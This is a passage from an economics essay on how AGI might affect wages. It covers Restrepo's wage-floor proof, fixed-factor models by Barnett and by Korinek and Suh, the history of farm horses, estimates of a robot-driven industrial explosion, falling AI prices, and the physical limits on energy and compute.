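Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. The proof uses an imagined zone where people live and work exactly as they did before.

If a small, representative group of workers moved to the zone, constant returns mean they would produce as much per person as people did before AGI, which is what they used to earn. The rest of the economy would lose their current marginal product, which is what they earn now. A competitive economy already arranges its workers and compute to produce as much as possible, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore earn at least as much now as they did before AGI. In the bread-and-wine economy with plenty of compute, a person who moved to the zone would produce 0.5 there, while the rest of the economy would lose 1.

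The result concerns only total wages, so people with some skills can lose as long as others gain more. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. The theorem therefore holds for the winemakers even though their pay fell from 5 to 1, because they still earn more than the original 0.5. In a related objection, Thompson and colleagues say it is unclear whether workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation, and call the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo suggests.

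The proof's biggest limitation, which Restrepo points out himself, is that it assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy in limited supply, the people in the zone have to compete with the AGI economy for it.

Suppose one worker on one acre used to produce 1 unit a day, of which the worker received 0.6 and the landowner 0.4. AGI then makes the acre worth 3 units a day as a site for a data center. The worker can't go back to farming it, because the rent is three times the harvest. The proof still works if the worker and the acre move into the zone together, but it shows only that the wage and the rent add up to at least 1. The rent alone is 3, so the wage could be close to zero.

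Restrepo covers this case in a footnote. He argues that the combined income from work, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." But this helps only people who own some of them. He also expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage to wages. Thompson and colleagues reply that his results would then require AI to replace the materials, space and energy used in production, as well as labor. They say rare earth minerals, for example, could limit growth regardless of AGI.

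### If compute stops growing

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing. They show that annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. But these figures are for general-purpose processors, and the performance per dollar of AI chips is still rising quickly.

Their example of a task that might need vastly more compute also became outdated quickly. In August 2025, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was 16 percent, compared with a human average of 62 percent. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

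In September 2025, Marc Bara of ESADE Business School published an extension of the model that allows for limited compute. He starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, often take a computer far more calculation than logic or mathematics. Bara argues that people could keep a positive share of income if automating some essential physical work is expensive enough.

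He describes this as relaxing Restrepo's assumption that all work costs the same to automate, but α already differs from job to job in Restrepo's model. A worker in a job with a very high α earns a high wage, but the labor share still falls to zero.

Bara's main theorem gets a different result by assuming that AI can never do some essential physical work, however much compute it has. This assumption rules out AGI as Restrepo defines it, but the result is correct. If AI could never make wine in the bread-and-wine economy, people would receive half of all income forever. With a million units of compute, they would earn 50 units a day instead of 1.

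Bara proves less for the case where compute stops growing and automation is merely very expensive. He shows that people keep some of the physical work, but his condition already assumes that they do some of it in the long run. He proves nothing about their share of income in this case, although his abstract claims that it stays positive.

Bara also gives a numerical example in which AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. These dates seem to rest on a mistake in the units. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI compute as 10²² operations per second, but the example uses 10²² operations per year. With the units corrected, AI would have enough compute for the cognitive work from the start and would take over physical work in about year 6. However, the example has only about half a million full-time workers. With three billion, AI would take over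 physical work in about year 49, if compute grows by 22 percent a year as Bara assumes.

Bara is still right that a lasting limit on compute would change the outcome. In Restrepo's own formula, the labor share goes to zero only because Q keeps growing. If compute in the bread-and-wine economy stopped growing at 400 units, people would permanently keep half of all income. If it stopped at 10,000, they would keep 3.8 percent, though their wage would be the same.

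## The argument that shared land, energy and minerals push wages down

Restrepo's proof that AGI can't lower total wages no longer holds once the people in his no-AGI zone have to outbid data centers for land. Other economists think this kind of competition will eventually determine what people earn. A farmer with no land, tractor or seeds produces very little, as the LessWrong essay *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* points out, and AI may make better use of all three. If so, a shortage that holds back AI could hurt people more than it protects them.

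### More workers on the same land

Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI in January 2025, starts from the textbook formula in which doubling both labor and capital leaves the wage unchanged. He justifies that property with a thought experiment. An exact copy of the Earth, with the same workers, tools and land, would produce as much as the original, so two Earths would produce twice as much as one. But nobody can copy the land. He therefore adds a third input, W, which stands for land or any other fixed factor:

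$$Y = A L^{a} K^{b} W^{c}, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

Suppose again that AGI adds nine machine workers for every human one and that capital grows tenfold. When the formula contained only labor and capital, the human wage stayed the same. If we add land to the formula and a tenth of income goes to landowners (a = 0.54, b = 0.36, c = 0.1), output grows only about eightfold. The wage falls by 21 percent because each worker, human or machine, has as much capital as before but a tenth as much land.

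Barnett compares this to the thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. Farmland was scarce and technology improved slowly, so a growing population pushed wages down to subsistence, a pattern economists call Malthusian. Wages rose above that level when invention began to outpace population growth. Barnett expects AGI to speed up invention again, and he thinks wages could keep rising for many years after firms start using it widely. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, he argues, each addition to the AI workforce will lower wages.

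Wages would have a lower floor in this new Malthusian economy than in the old one. When wages fell below subsistence in the past, people starved, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. In the new economy, starvation might not make labor scarcer, because owners would keep adding AI workers as long as each one earned more than it cost to run, and that cost could be less than what a person must spend on food. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models humans and machines as two populations that draw on the same fixed supply of land and energy. Each population's growth rate depends on how much its members consume.

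Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The 20-year figure seems to depend less on land than on factories and infrastructure, which might grow more slowly than the number of AI workers. Doubling the US railroad network would take years of planning and permits, while the world's compute doubles every few years. The 100-year figure requires technological progress to slow down within the century, and the 30,000-year calculation is not much evidence for that. But AGI could bring the slowdown closer, because faster research would use up the possible improvements sooner.

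These forecasts are only about wages. Barnett is "broadly optimistic" about people's welfare because they could have other income. But he doesn't rule out that people will lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and then they couldn't rely on wages instead.

### A model with a fixed supply of minerals

Korinek and Suh reach a similar result with a more detailed model, in which production consists of many tasks and machines can gradually do more of them. As long as the tasks machines can't do keep everyone busy, a worker earns more than a machine. Eventually, so few of these tasks remain that some people have to do tasks machines can also do. Labor is then no longer scarce, so one more worker is worth exactly as much as one more machine, and all wages fall to that level.

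They then add a fixed factor, M, which stands for minerals or matter in general, such as the rare earths that go into chips. Once labor has lost its scarcity, output and the wage are

$$Y = A(K+L)^{\alpha}M^{1-\alpha}, \qquad w = \alpha A(K+L)^{\alpha-1}M^{1-\alpha}$$

K now includes robots and chips as well as factories, and α is the share of income that goes to labor and capital together. The formula adds K and L because capital and labor can substitute for each other. The exponent α − 1 is negative, so the wage falls as K + L grows.

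Under their Proposition 10, labor always loses its scarcity when there is a fixed factor and the share of tasks that machines can do keeps rising toward 100 percent, whether or not machines ever learn the last few tasks. Without a fixed factor, wages could rise forever, because capital could grow fast enough to make the remaining human tasks more and more valuable. With a fixed factor, each additional machine has less of it to work with and earns a lower return. Investors eventually stop adding machines, but automation continues until the tasks that only people can do are too few to occupy all workers.

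The wage then settles at

$$w = R = \rho + \delta$$

where R is the yearly return on one unit of capital, ρ is the return investors demand for waiting, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Korinek and Suh generally set ρ at 0.04 and δ at 0.10, which gives a wage of 0.14. Their main simulations, which have no fixed factor, start from a wage of about 1.4, and full automation lowers it to 0.5. The amount of M does not appear in the result. If the economy had twice as many minerals, it would end up with more machines and more output, but the same wage.

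In one simulation, a fixed factor, M, receives 10 percent of income, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Even without AGI, wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after about 25. Without the fixed factor, the same slow automation raises wages by roughly 2 percent a year indefinitely. But the simulation also holds other technology, A, constant, so automation is the only kind of progress. Land was just as fixed over the last two centuries, and wages rose anyway because other technology improved too.

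### If capital and labor grow a thousandfold

How much a fixed factor lowers wages depends on its share of income. The table below applies Korinek and Suh's formula to a case where capital and labor together grow 1,000-fold after labor is no longer scarce, while M and A stay the same.

| | M gets 10% of income (α = 0.9) | M gets 30% of income (α = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 501 times as high | 126 times as high |
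| Wage | Falls by 50% | Falls by 87% |
| Rent for one unit of M | 501 times as high | 126 times as high |
| Rise in productivity (A) that would keep the wage level | 2-fold | 8-fold |

A halving of wages is a surprisingly small effect for a thousandfold expansion, and AGI could plausibly double productivity. Even at the 1 percent annual growth in Barnett's example, productivity would double in only 70 years, though an eightfold rise would take more than 200. The formula also assumes that M's share of income stays constant, but that share would change if producers found it easier or harder to use less of the minerals as prices rose.

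Workers do much worse if they need to rent some of M themselves. In both columns, a day's pay rents only a thousandth as much M as before. Higher productivity doesn't help, because it raises the wage and the rent by the same proportion. This may not matter much for food if farmers learn to grow more on less land, but housing is a harder problem. Korinek and Stiglitz warn, in a passage quoted in *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, that rich landowners may take the best locations near a city's center and leave workers with cheaper housing at the edge.

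Korinek (2021) argues in a set of slides that all the gains from technology that replaces workers eventually go to the owners of land and energy. This fits the model, even though M receives only 10 or 30 percent of income. Nearly all the rest goes to the owners of machines, but in the long run that income only covers wear on the machines and the return the owners require for waiting.

### Whether technology can keep up

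The table may make the problem look easier to solve than it is, because it treats productivity and capital as independent. When A doubles, the return on machines rises, so investors build more of them until it falls back to 14 percent. With α = 0.9, that takes 1,024 times as much capital, which also pushes the wage back down to where it started.

Steady progress raises wages somewhat more than a single improvement does. If A grows by 2 percent a year and α is 0.9, Korinek and Suh's equations imply that output grows by 20 percent a year and the wage settles at 0.54. That is almost four times the wage with no progress, but well below the starting wage of 1.4. In Restrepo's extension, wages could keep rising with technology because compute grows at a given rate regardless of how much it earns.

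Korinek and Suh themselves describe how technology might do better. If machines also do research, more machines produce more ideas, which increase output and pay for still more machines. They show that growth then accelerates without limit once

$$\frac{\Gamma}{(1-\Phi)(1-\theta)} > 1$$

where Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, Φ is the share of production tasks they can do, and θ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers find more. Suppose machines can do half of all research tasks and new ideas get harder to find (θ = −1). Growth then takes off when machines can do more than three quarters of production tasks. Wages rise without limit along with output, and in the paper's illustration this happens shortly after year 10.

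However, this version of the model leaves out M. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to hold back both production and research eventually, but they call a model with both effects "beyond the scope" of their paper, so they don't show which effect is stronger. If M were included, wages would keep rising only if growth kept accelerating, which can't go on forever in a finite world. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, similarly expect that AI could cause explosive growth for some time, until it runs into limits such as land or energy.

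### Ricardo and Hanson

Ricardo once believed that machinery was good for everyone. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to his main work, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, and disowned "doctrines which I now think erroneous." He had come to think that machines could be "injurious to the labouring class," a phrase Tabarrok quotes at the start of his post.

This idea and Ricardo's theory that population growth enriches landowners together come close to Barnett's argument, but Ricardo never combined them. Salvadori and a co-author call this omission remarkable.

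Hanson (2001) gave an early version of the modern argument in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*. At first, computers do only the jobs where their advantage is greatest, and they raise wages by making the remaining human jobs more valuable. Once computers become cheap enough to do every job, investors can choose between ordinary computers and machine workers, so both have to earn the same return, which falls with the price of computers. Human workers compete with machine workers, so human wages fall just as fast.

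Hanson illustrates this with an example in which computer prices halve every two years. The world economy then grows by 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent, and doubles every 18 months. After ten years, a wage of $30 an hour would have fallen to less than $1, while the economy would be about 90 times as large. His assumption about prices has held up well for AI chips. He also cites a separate projection that the world economy would double every one to two years from around 2025, which has not held up.

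Wages in Hanson's model fall because machines get cheaper, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model a machine always costs the same amount of output to build. This difference affects how far wages can fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that when AI is a perfect substitute for workers, adding more of it lowers both the wage and the rent that AI earns. If AI always costs the same to make, the falling rent eventually leads investors to stop adding more, and the wage stops falling. If AI keeps getting cheaper, investors can keep adding it and the wage can keep falling.

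Hanson allows that wages can rise with the economy if people are willing to spend a constant share of their income on services that only humans can provide, perhaps for the status of having a real person serve them. People can also get much richer without high wages if they keep owning a constant share of capital. The economist Bryan Caplan describes this second possibility in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, where he summarizes Hanson's view as wages falling to subsistence for humans and robots alike while humans continue to consume far more than subsistence.

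### What happened to the horses

American records are good enough to check whether competition for land made working horses too expensive to keep. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report that the number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. They also estimate how much pulling power tractors added.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms (million horsepower) | Tractors (million horsepower) |
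|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 |

A farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. Around 1900, working animals ate the crops from more than a quarter of US cropland. The area needed to feed them shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fiber for people. Dairy cows and beef cattle took over most of another 80 million acres of pasture.

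Prices don't fit the idea that horses lost their land to more profitable uses. If other users had bid the land away, feed would have become more expensive. Instead, hay became much cheaper, because each tractor that replaced a team of horses left more feed for the others. Horses got cheaper too, and by 1925 a grown horse cost less than half as much as in 1915, after inflation. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that these falling prices helped horses stay competitive for longer.

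The main scarce resource that horses used up was people's time. According to official estimates, by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of animal care a year. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) found that work animals had persisted most in parts of the South where labor was cheap and farmers had only a few acres of cotton or tobacco.

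Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, also attributes the decline of horses to the cost of city land for stables. The number of horses outside farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, while the number of working animals on farms was still near its peak. But cars and trucks may explain this difference just as well, since the first tractor that could do most farm jobs only appeared in 1924.

The example of horses therefore shows that a machine can displace a worker even while the worker's food gets cheaper. But tractors needed far less land than the animals they replaced, so they didn't displace horses by making land scarcer. Barnett's argument holds only if AI, unlike tractors, uses so much land and energy that both become more expensive for people.

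The number of horses fell because breeders raised fewer of them once a grown horse sold for too little to justify the cost of raising it. In 1940, only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, although by 1956 almost half did. About 85 percent of those still on farms in 1956 did at least one day of farm work that year, but two thirds of the farms that worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days.

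Tabarrok wrote *What About the Horses* partly in answer to Barnett. He argues that engines were better than horses at everything by about the same factor, so horses had nothing to specialize in. Horses also couldn't use new technology, since "they can't drive a tractor." Most of the extra income from engines went to goods and services that horses couldn't provide.

His first two points don't fit the history very well. Early tractors couldn't weed between rows of growing crops, and they were poor at hauling until manufacturers gave them rubber tires in the 1930s. In 1940, about four fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules, often for jobs that the tractor did badly. Horses had specialized, much as Tabarrok expects people to do, but this protected them only until engineers improved the tractor at one job after another. Technology had also helped horses earlier. *Learning more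 from horse employment history* notes that a horse could pull 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. Even during the railway age, the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because horses were needed to carry goods to and from the stations.

Tabarrok is right that people, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them, but this protects owners' incomes better than it protects wages. Although he mentions that returns might diminish because the best factory sites are taken, his reply to Barnett is mainly about whether AI and people are perfect substitutes. A person with different strengths from AI can still lose a job that needs land if AI can pay more for the land.

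The worst case Tabarrok imagines is one where robots improve a lot while AI's intelligence stagnates. Fairly expensive robots would then replace many workers without adding much to technology or income. He thinks this is possible but unlikely. It is close to the case in the thousandfold table, where K grows and A does not.

There are also human precedents. In *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's principle gave Europeans no reason to leave Native Americans their land. The land could be worth more to Europeans than trade with the people who lived on it. But Europeans took much of that land by force, so the case is better evidence about property rights than about wages. Smith's example of India in the late 1800s is closer to what Barnett fears. Growing cash crops for distant buyers probably worsened a famine there that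 killed millions of people. Those people could still work, but they could not pay as much as the distant buyers for what the land produced.

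## The argument that AI will end the shortages

Barnett's forecast and Korinek and Suh's model both assume that some input people need stays in limited supply. An optimist about AI can reject that assumption. When an input gets expensive, its users have a reason to design products without it, use it more efficiently, or produce more of it. AGI would provide as many engineers for this work as the available compute could run. By the 1860s, coal had relieved England's shortage of land in much the same way. There may also be much room to redesign computers, since the human brain runs on sugar and oxygen and needs no silicon or rare earths.

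This argument is weakest on timing. A new kind of chip needs new tools, then a new factory, then months of test production, and extra engineers can't do all these steps at once. A fifteen-year shortage of housing or power would last for much of a person's working life, even if AI eventually ended it.

### How fast a robot-run industry could double

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, use the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that might follow once robots can build factories, power plants and more robots without human help. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the speed of this growth from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the machines and buildings each industry owns. If $100 worth of robots, machines and buildings can produce another $100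 worth of the same mix in a year, after replacing what wears out, the economy can double every year. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate for many industries that depend on one another.

*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, from Binder's longer series on LessWrong, estimates that an economy using American production methods from 2017, with robots doing all the work, would double its output roughly every year. It notes that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reached a similar figure in 2025. Today's economy grows much more slowly because there is little point in building factories without workers to staff them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. Robots could staff those factories, and a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. If owners reinvested only half of output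 and people consumed the rest, output would still double every 20 months.

Raw materials barely slow this growth. Mining is about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its costs has little effect on the total. Oil is the exception, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining supply. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years.

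*The AI industrial explosion part 4* compares how long each sector's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it needs from other sectors. In an all-electric economy that runs on today's solar panels, the times are very uneven:

| Sector | Time to reproduce its own equipment |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 19 days |
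| Computing | 10 days |

Energy is therefore the tightest bottleneck. But in the version of the model that still uses fossil fuels, making energy free would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

The ten-day figure for computing suggests that a chip shortage would do little to protect wages, but it is one of the less convincing estimates. A commenter on part 1 argued that advanced chips could still be the main bottleneck because the industry is so complex and has such long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but granted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. More spending can buy more of an average product in the tables, but not necessarily more of one very specialized machine.

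Better methods could shorten the doubling time. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* puts it at four to eight months if manufacturers adapt their methods to robots. Part 4 describes solar panels made as thin plastic films that last only a year. In about 10 days, a system of these panels, including storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines, could generate as much energy as it took to build. Adding the factories and delays gives a doubling time of about 16 days. Nobody makes these panels at scale, and making enough to supply around five times today's world energy use would exhaust known reserves of iodine and cesium, so the 16-day estimate is closer to a limit than a forecast.

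### From today's economy to an automated one

All of these rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* points out that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to switch at once. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AGI arrived, and another two to double again.

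In the meantime, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise during this stage, and thinks more people might work in factories. An industrial explosion would therefore make shortages worse at first. A construction worker could prosper for a few years, while an office worker who had just lost a job to AI would face higher prices.

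Robot production is also starting from a low level and, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, has been doubling about every three years. The current supply of precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, would limit humanoid production to around 500,000 a year, which is about 30 times current output but tiny next to a human workforce of billions.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10 percent a year is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline, although they expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly. This conflicts with Binder less than it seems to, because they forecast GDP by a certain date, while Binder calculates physical output after AGI exists. Binder doesn't convert that output into GDP because prices would change so much. But if Moll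 and Imas are right about the date, output would take about 14 years to double even at 5 percent growth, so supplies of energy and housing could stay tight for a long time after AI had started to replace workers.

### The loop in Epoch AI's GATE model

Binder assumes AGI from the start. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, also covers the period before AI can do everything. In the model, an imaginary planner buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software. This raises effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The planner uses some of it to train models that can take over more tasks and the rest to run them, which adds digital workers to the tasks AI can already do. Output rises, and the planner spends part of the increase on more chips.

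The share of tasks that AI can do rises with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much compute to do every task as it needs to start taking over new ones. Each tenfold increase within that range then automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start.

Several things slow the loop down. Chip factories and their suppliers can't expand overnight, so the model makes rapid growth more expensive. Relative to its normal price, new compute costs

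$$\frac{(1+z)^{\chi}-1}{\chi z}$$

where z measures how fast the planner adds compute compared with the existing stock, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. If χ is 3 and z is 0.1, the planner pays about 10 percent more than normal. At z = 1 the price is 2.3 times normal, and at z = 3 it is 7 times normal.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete at about 30 percent a year, so without new investment half the stock would be gone in a little over two years. Progress in hardware and software slows as each approaches a maximum, and the heat from computing limits how much compute anyone can use.

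GATE leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI itself, which probably makes it too pessimistic about growth. Its planner invests for everyone's benefit and, in the basic version, knows in advance how automation will unfold, which makes the model too optimistic. The model tracks output and consumption for a typical household, but not wages. It is also of little use for judging whether AI can overcome a shortage of land or natural resources, because users decide whether to include a fixed factor. It is more useful for studying how quickly a limit on compute can be overcome.

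### The falling price of AI work

Developers can also relieve a shortage by getting the same work out of fewer chips. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

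The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. For April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) that each model used on a test by the cheapest available price. This accounts for newer models often writing much more before they answer. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can run and which therefore sell at close to cost, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a decline of about 3-fold a year.

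Only part of the price decline therefore comes from using fewer chips or less energy. Better algorithms let the same chip do about three times as much work each year, and better hardware adds to that. But a seller can also lower the price by accepting a smaller profit, which saves no electricity.

But the price is what matters to a worker who competes with AI. Chip improvements alone would take almost twelve years to produce the hundredfold price drop that cut the pay of Smith's doctor to $2 an hour. If the price of AI work falls 13-fold a year, the same drop takes less than two years, and at 5-fold it takes less than three. Real medical work may not get cheaper that fast. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that the cost of finished work includes retries, checking and a person's approval, which test scores don't measure. Another pointed out that AI companies are losing money,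 so some of the price decline may come from investors subsidizing customers.

### Whether cheaper AI uses fewer resources

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. AI could follow the same pattern. Suppose that AI work comes to need g times less compute and energy, that its price falls by the same factor, and that each 1 percent fall in price leads customers to buy about ε percent more of it. Total use of compute and energy then changes by a factor of

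$$g^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

When efficiency triples, total use falls by 42 percent if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises by 73 percent if ε is 1.5.

So far, total use has gone up. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available models on a test costs 3 to 18 times more each year, even though reaching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. On the GPQA Diamond test, they associate about half of the measured progress with higher spending on each run.

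None of this evidence measures ε cleanly, because the models became better as well as cheaper, and investors were also paying for what they hoped AI would become. Demand for some kinds of work will also run out, since a contract needs to be translated into a given language only once. But ε is likely to be high for AI that can do any job, because when the price of AI work drops just below a human wage, employers can switch a whole occupation to AI, and use of chips and electricity jumps. Efficiency gains that let AI replace workers are therefore unlikely to leave more electricity for those workers' homes.

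### Physical limits

Growth of this kind has to stop somewhere, but physics allows a great deal of it first. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, a joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that a simple calculation erases about 10 bits, so a joule could power 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. Current chip technology may reach its limits after about a 200-fold improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

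Solar power can end a shortage of energy, but on a large enough scale it creates a shortage of land. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. Part 4 of Binder's series implies a much lower limit. Covering all the land on Earth with the thin panels it describes would yield 6,000 terawatts (trillion watts), about 300 times what the world uses now, but would leave no land for farms or homes. Even 1,000 terawatts would take a sixth of all land.

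Nuclear power needs less land but adds heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, whereas nuclear reactors and fossil fuels release additional heat. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Waste heat equal to 1 percent of that, or about 1,200 terawatts, would have roughly 60 percent of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models how exponential growth in energy use would heat planets until they lost their liquid water.

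Starting from 20 terawatts, growing energy use would reach these limits surprisingly soon:

| Growth in energy use | Years until waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years until use equals 6,000 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 208 | 288 |
| 10% a year | 43 | 60 |
| Doubling every year | 6 | 8 |

The middle column assumes that all the energy adds heat, as nuclear power does. An industrial explosion at Binder's pace could therefore run into serious trouble within a decade, unless industry moved off the planet or slowed down.

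These limits would still come far too late to protect anyone's job. GATE caps usable compute at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, assuming very efficient chips and heat output limited to 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches Earth. If replacing a person takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, that much compute could run about 600 trillion digital workers, or more than 70,000 per living person. If replacing a person takes 100 times as much compute, there would still be over 700 per person.

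### Computing in orbit

Data centers in space would avoid the limits on land and waste heat. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which would put its AI chips on solar-powered satellites, and said it planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. Google estimated that launch prices might fall below $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching and running a data center in space would cost roughly as much as the energy for one on the ground. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital data centers.

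A solar panel in a suitable orbit receives almost constant sunlight of about 1,360 watts per square meter, compared with a round-the-clock average of about 200 at a sunny site on the ground. Cooling is harder in orbit because there is no air or water to carry heat away. At room temperature, each side of a radiator gives off at most about 460 watts per square meter, so a one-megawatt satellite would need around 1,100 square meters of two-sided radiator. But the heat goes into space instead of the atmosphere. Davidson and colleagues put the upper limit on solar power in space at about a billion times the limit on Earth.

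Orbital data centers would reduce the demand for land and grid power, but they would need just as many chips as data centers on the ground. This could be very good for people who depend on wages, because AI would stop competing with households for electricity, while chips could stay scarce for as long as factories had trouble meeting demand.

### Opposite effects on wages

Ending a shortage of chips and ending a shortage of energy or land affect workers in opposite ways. Scarce chips protect wages in Smith's argument, and scarce land or energy lowers them in Barnett's. The positions covered so far fit into a table:

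| | Energy and land stay scarce | Energy and land become plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips stay scarce** | People keep well-paid work, and AI can't bid up energy and land very far (Smith) | People keep well-paid work, and necessities get cheap |
| **Chips become plentiful** | AI pushes wages down and makes energy and land expensive (Barnett) | Wages settle at the value of the compute a worker saves, and necessities get cheap (Restrepo) |

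We can therefore infer little about wages from the general claim that AI creates abundance. Suppose the doctor who used to earn $200 an hour needs $10 of that for food, housing and energy. If cheap compute cuts her pay to $2, she can live on it only if those necessities become 80 percent cheaper. If $3 of the $10 is rent for land, and land doesn't get cheaper, she can't live on her pay even if everything else is free.

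The order in which the shortages end also affects workers. In Binder's table, computing can reproduce itself in days, electricity takes more than a year, and land can't be reproduced at all. If the real economy follows that order, it will pass through the worst case for workers, with plentiful chips and scarce energy, before it reaches the case Restrepo describes. If chip factories instead take longer to build than power plants, workers could have some very good years first.

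Supply also has to keep growing, because a one-time increase in Korinek and Suh's fixed factor doesn't raise the long-run wage of 0.14. In their equations, 20 percent annual growth in supply has the same effect as 2 percent annual progress in technology, which raises that wage to 0.54. But at 20 percent growth, energy use would rise from 20 terawatts to 6,000 in about 31 years. If energy supply then stopped growing and technological progress didn't make up for it, the wage would fall back toward 0.14.

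## How easily energy, capital and labor replace one another

Barnett's formula and the one Korinek and Suh use for minerals both keep the fixed resource's share of income constant, however scarce the resource becomes. If land gets ten times as expensive relative to labor, firms in these formulas use a tenth as much land per worker. This may overstate how easily firms can replace a scarce resource, and the effect on wages depends heavily on how easily they can. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent.

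Suppose the price of energy doubles relative to everything else. At an elasticity of 1, firms halve the energy they use per unit of other inputs, so energy's share of costs stays the same. At 0.5 they cut it by 29 percent, and at 0.2 by only 13 percent, so energy's share rises. At zero they can't cut it at all, because they must use inputs in fixed proportions. Above 1, they cut it by more than half, so energy's share falls.

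### When one input stays fixed

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function assumes that this number stays the same however scarce an input gets:

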